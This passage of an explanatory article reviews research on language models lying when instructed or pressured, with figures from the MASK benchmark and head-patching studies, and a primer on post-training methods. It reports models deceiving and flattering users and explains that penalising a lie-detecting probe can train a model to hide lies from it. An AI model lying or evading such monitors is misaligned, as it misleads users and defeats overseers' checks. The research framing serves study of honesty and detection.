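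Instructed dishonesty is still worth studying as a form of misuse. The order to lie is in the system prompt, which in a real product comes from the company that runs the chatbot, and users may never see it. A business could deceive its customers by giving its chatbot such an order, whatever the model "intended". Instructed dishonesty is weaker evidence about models that might deceive the people who give the orders, which is the case that worries most safety researchers. Campbell and colleagues call their setting a "toy scenario" and name selling a product and swaying political beliefs as more realistic ones.

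### Do the heads carry the lie or the instruction?

Each patch came from an honest run on the same statement, so the copied numbers could have carried either the instruction to be honest, leaving the model to work out the answer, or the correct answer itself. One could test this by copying from an honest run on a different statement, which the paper doesn't do. If the heads carry the instruction, the patched model should still judge its own statement correctly, but if they carry the answer, it should give the answer for the other statement.

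Later work on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, points towards the instruction. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) set heads to zero instead of copying anything into them. They used questions on which the model rarely erred when honest and nearly always lied when told to. Zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate of its ordinary mistakes. Zeros can't supply a correct answer, so the truth must have been available elsewhere in the model. In one example, the model was told to make something up and described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads zeroed, it identified him as the founder of Amazon.

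Huan and colleagues also traced how the instruction to lie affects the answer. Between the question and the answer, a chat model processes a few formatting tokens that mark the change of speaker. At these tokens, the model attended to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. At the final token, it then used the result around layer 13. Blocking these paths disrupted the lie. This may explain the jump in the 2023 results, which falls near the same boundary in the text. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a matching change in the same model. Its internal features differed most sharply between truthful and deceptive instructions around layers 10 to 15, but were similar under truthful and neutral instructions.

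Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, come closest to the missing test. They averaged each head's output over many lying runs and inserted that average into honest runs. Because the average covers many statements, it can carry the instruction to lie but not the answer to a particular statement. A handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the effect, while the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The 2023 paper lacks this comparison with random heads.

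If the 46 heads work in the same way, patching them has much the same effect as rewriting the prompt. Patching would show where the model processes an instruction to lie, but would do little to stop a model that lies without being told to.

Yang and colleagues also show that the reversal isn't specific to lying. They measured the angle between the truth directions under honest and lying prompts, and found that it widened gradually from parallel to nearly opposite. The same thing happened when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and in a task unrelated to honesty, where the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's position. Reversing an answer seems to be a general operation, so a monitor that treated it as a sign of deceit would also flag innocent changes of viewpoint. Still, the reversal seems closely tied to lying on command.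 In a comparison of 15 chat models, using much the same statements and instruction as the 2023 paper, the large models showed the reversal, while a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which never lied when told to, did not.

The set of 46 may not be complete either. Patching shows that the heads are enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them to lie. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that this difference matters in large models. Pandey ranked heads by how strongly they respond in instructed lying and in sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. In Llama-3.3-70B, the top 72 heads for each had 26 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Patching a shared set of heads had the expected effect in models of this size, but removing the set did not, probably because other heads do the same job. In a small model, Gemma-2-2B,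 silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. Those heads apparently carry a signal that a statement is wrong, so losing them made the model less honest, the opposite of what Huan and colleagues saw. The heads that matter for lying may thus include some that help produce a lie and others that detect the error.

### Lies without an order

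Guo went on to work on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) and was first author of *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). Ren, by then at the Center for AI Safety, led a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", or presenting greater capability as greater safety. Ren then led work on a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, rather than when instructed to lie.

The benchmark is MASK, introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,500 cases, each built around a fact. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as writing on behalf of someone the truth would embarrass. In separate neutral prompts, the model is asked for the same fact three times, with two indirect questions added when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure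 contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is correct. Evasions and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies.

This fixes a weakness of the 2023 design, where the researchers had to assume that the 70B model knew what the 7B model knew. Ren and colleagues also excluded obvious role-play, such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese". A bare order to answer wrongly comes close to such role-play, although they cite the Llama paper among documented cases of deceptive behaviour. They still don't measure intent, and rely on situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone. Anthropic has used MASK scenarios to collect examples of lies because researchers can check whether a model contradicts its stated belief without settling what it intended.

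Among ten leading models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6%) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its reply matched their verdict 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that the contradictions were not just confusion.

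The search for heads has moved in the same direction. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, including a bluffing card game and the sale of a faulty car, without telling them to deceive. They looked for the sentence in a model's written reasoning after which a deceptive outcome became much more likely. They used only the card game to select between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. Patching these heads with activations from honest reasoning made the deceptive sentence 31 to 77% less likely in the other four situations, a much larger reduction than patching random heads produced.

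That is much better evidence than the 2023 paper had that a few heads can influence deception when nobody has told the model to deceive. The effect on behaviour was smaller. Steering one model through its selected heads for 50 tokens lowered its rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%, and the model could still reverse its decision afterwards. The labels are also rough. In a maze game, any advice that wasn't on a shortest route counted as deceptive, so some of these "lies" may have been mistakes.

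## Later roles and public commentary, 2024 to 2026

Campbell's path after 2023 is harder to trace than those of Ren and Guo, who kept publishing. On the homepage, Campbell announces a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Less certain evidence, from an account on the social network X, later links Campbell to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

### Carnegie Mellon

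Campbell was due to start the PhD in autumn 2024. On the homepage, Campbell lists language-model agents, evaluation and alignment as current interests, and mentions interpretability and honesty only as undergraduate work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code or using a web browser. Evaluation means measuring what models can do and how they behave. The lie detector in *Representation Engineering* still needed this kind of measurement.

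Campbell had already worked with people at Carnegie Mellon. When *Representation Engineering* came out, Zou was a doctoral student there and two of its senior authors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, were professors. Either professor could plausibly have become Campbell's adviser, but the homepage doesn't name one. It describes Campbell as an "incoming" student, which is evidence of a plan to enrol but doesn't confirm enrolment or any later research.

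### The X account

The X account @jam3scampbell may well be Campbell's, but nothing confirms it. In a June 2026 listing, the account had the name James Campbell, the biography "post training @OpenAI" and about 50,000 followers. Its handle matches the name of the GitHub account with the ARENA course material pinned, but Campbell's homepage uses a different GitHub name, jamescampbell57. James Campbell is also a common name, and the biography doesn't mention either university or either paper.

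If the account is Campbell's, the PhD probably didn't proceed normally. American doctorates in computer science usually take five years or more, and less than two had passed since the planned start. Campbell might have left, taken leave or never enrolled, or the OpenAI role might have been temporary, alongside the degree. The biography has no start date, and a listing from June can't establish who worked at OpenAI in December.

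The listing also gives the account's frequent topics: model progress, agents, model memory, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and timelines for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It doesn't show what Campbell thinks about any of them, since someone who often posts about AGI timelines could expect AGI in two years or in fifty, and could be joking. The homepage lists alignment as an interest but contains no predictions about AI and no position on its dangers.

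### Post-training at OpenAI

At OpenAI, "post training" could refer to several kinds of work. The job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes a team that improves pretrained models before they go into ChatGPT and the API, which other companies use to access the models. This work is the last research step before release and includes making the models "safe, efficient, and reliable". OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* describes a "Personal AGI" team in nearly identical words, so this may be the same team under another name.

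A third advertisement, OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, is for a group that trains the agents in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The group's work includes coding, using computers and coordinating several agents, as well as factuality, following instructions and "calibrated reasoning". A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

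Post-training at OpenAI also covers how its models interact with people, work previously done by a Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers. In August 2025, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that this team would join the larger Post Training team, then led by Max Schwarzer, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report.

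Factuality and calibration are close to the subjects of Campbell's 2023 papers. But the biography doesn't name a team, and most of this work has little to do with lying, so the account's owner may not work on honesty.

### How post-training works

A newly pretrained model has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with another quiz question, because quizzes often list one question after another. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good answers, which makes it respond like an assistant.

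Much of the rest is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, the answer receives a numerical reward r(x, y), and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Policy gradient methods do this by moving the weights in the direction

E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y, E is an average over the model's own answers, and b is a baseline, often the average reward. Answers with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely.

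The school-grade example from *Representation Engineering* shows the arithmetic. The model's probabilities were 39.8% for the true grade, D, and 37.3% for C. Suppose a trainer rewards D with 1 and the other grades with 0, so that the average reward is 0.398. For simplicity, let training adjust the four scores that the model turns into these probabilities, and not the billions of weights behind them. Each score then changes by the grade's probability times the gap between its reward and the average:

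D: 0.398 × (1 − 0.398) = +0.240

C: 0.373 × (0 − 0.398) = −0.148

The scores for A and B each fall by about 0.05. After one step of size 1, the probability of D rises from 39.8% to 48.3%, and the probability of C falls to 30.7%. With enough steps, the model would output D almost every time.

The reward can come from people or from an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

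P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

σ is the function that linear probes use, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or by running the model's code against tests.

Josh McGrath of OpenAI, who has worked on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, discussed RLHF and RLVR in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, a podcast interview recorded at NeurIPS 2025. According to the episode, both are policy gradient methods that differ in their input data. In 2023, when Campbell was writing about honesty, post-training researchers were debating two algorithms, PPO and DPO. By late 2025, according to Latent Space, the real innovation was instead in data quality, in how far the reward can be trusted, and in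 getting good results from fewer tokens.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that discourages large changes in a single round of updates. It gives no credit for raising the probability of a rewarded answer beyond a set multiple of its old value, often 1.2. In the example, raising D's probability past about 47.8% would earn no further credit until the model had written a new batch of answers.

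DPO (direct preference optimisation) avoids the separate reward model. RLHF normally penalises a model for drifting away from its starting version, π₀, with a strength β. Under that penalty, the best possible model satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β).

Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to x. This term cancels in a comparison of two answers, so the formula for people's preferences becomes

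P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)]).

Everything on the right depends only on the model and its starting version. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the comparisons.

None of this algebra helps if the reward favours the wrong thing. Someone who judged the student's answers without seeing the gradebook might prefer the student who claims a B, and training would then teach the model to lie. An automatic check can encourage a different fault. Suppose it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it learns to guess every time. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing pays only when

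p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%, so a small change to the scoring rule can affect how openly a model expresses uncertainty.

### Reading a model and training it

In the probing and patching experiments of 2023, Campbell and the other researchers changed the prompt or the activations but not the model's weights, so the model was the same as before once the run ended. Post-training has lasting effects because it changes the weights, and the training signal usually depends only on the text that the model produces.

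The two kinds of work still overlap. Meta had post-trained Llama-2-70b-chat, the model in the Llama paper, to converse and follow instructions, and that training is probably part of why it readily lied when told to. LoRRA, from *Representation Engineering*, falls between the two kinds of work because it trains new weights to produce a chosen pattern of activations.

Rewarding correct text can make a model more truthful without making it more honest. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, rewarding it for answering "Canberra" might teach it the fact, or just which answer the trainer wants. To reward honesty, the trainer needs to estimate what the model believes. The trainer can do this by asking neutral questions, as in the MASK benchmark, and might also be able to use a probe.

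Using a probe in this way has a cost. Suppose a trainer subtracts a penalty whenever a probe detects lying:

r′ = r − λ p(lie), where p(lie) is the probe's output.

The model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, or by telling the same lie with different activations that the probe doesn't detect. The reward r′ doesn't distinguish between an honest model and one that has become harder to read. A developer who wants to check a finished model with a probe therefore has a reason to keep that probe out of training. Even then, ordinary post-training may shift the activations enough that the developer has to refit the probe.
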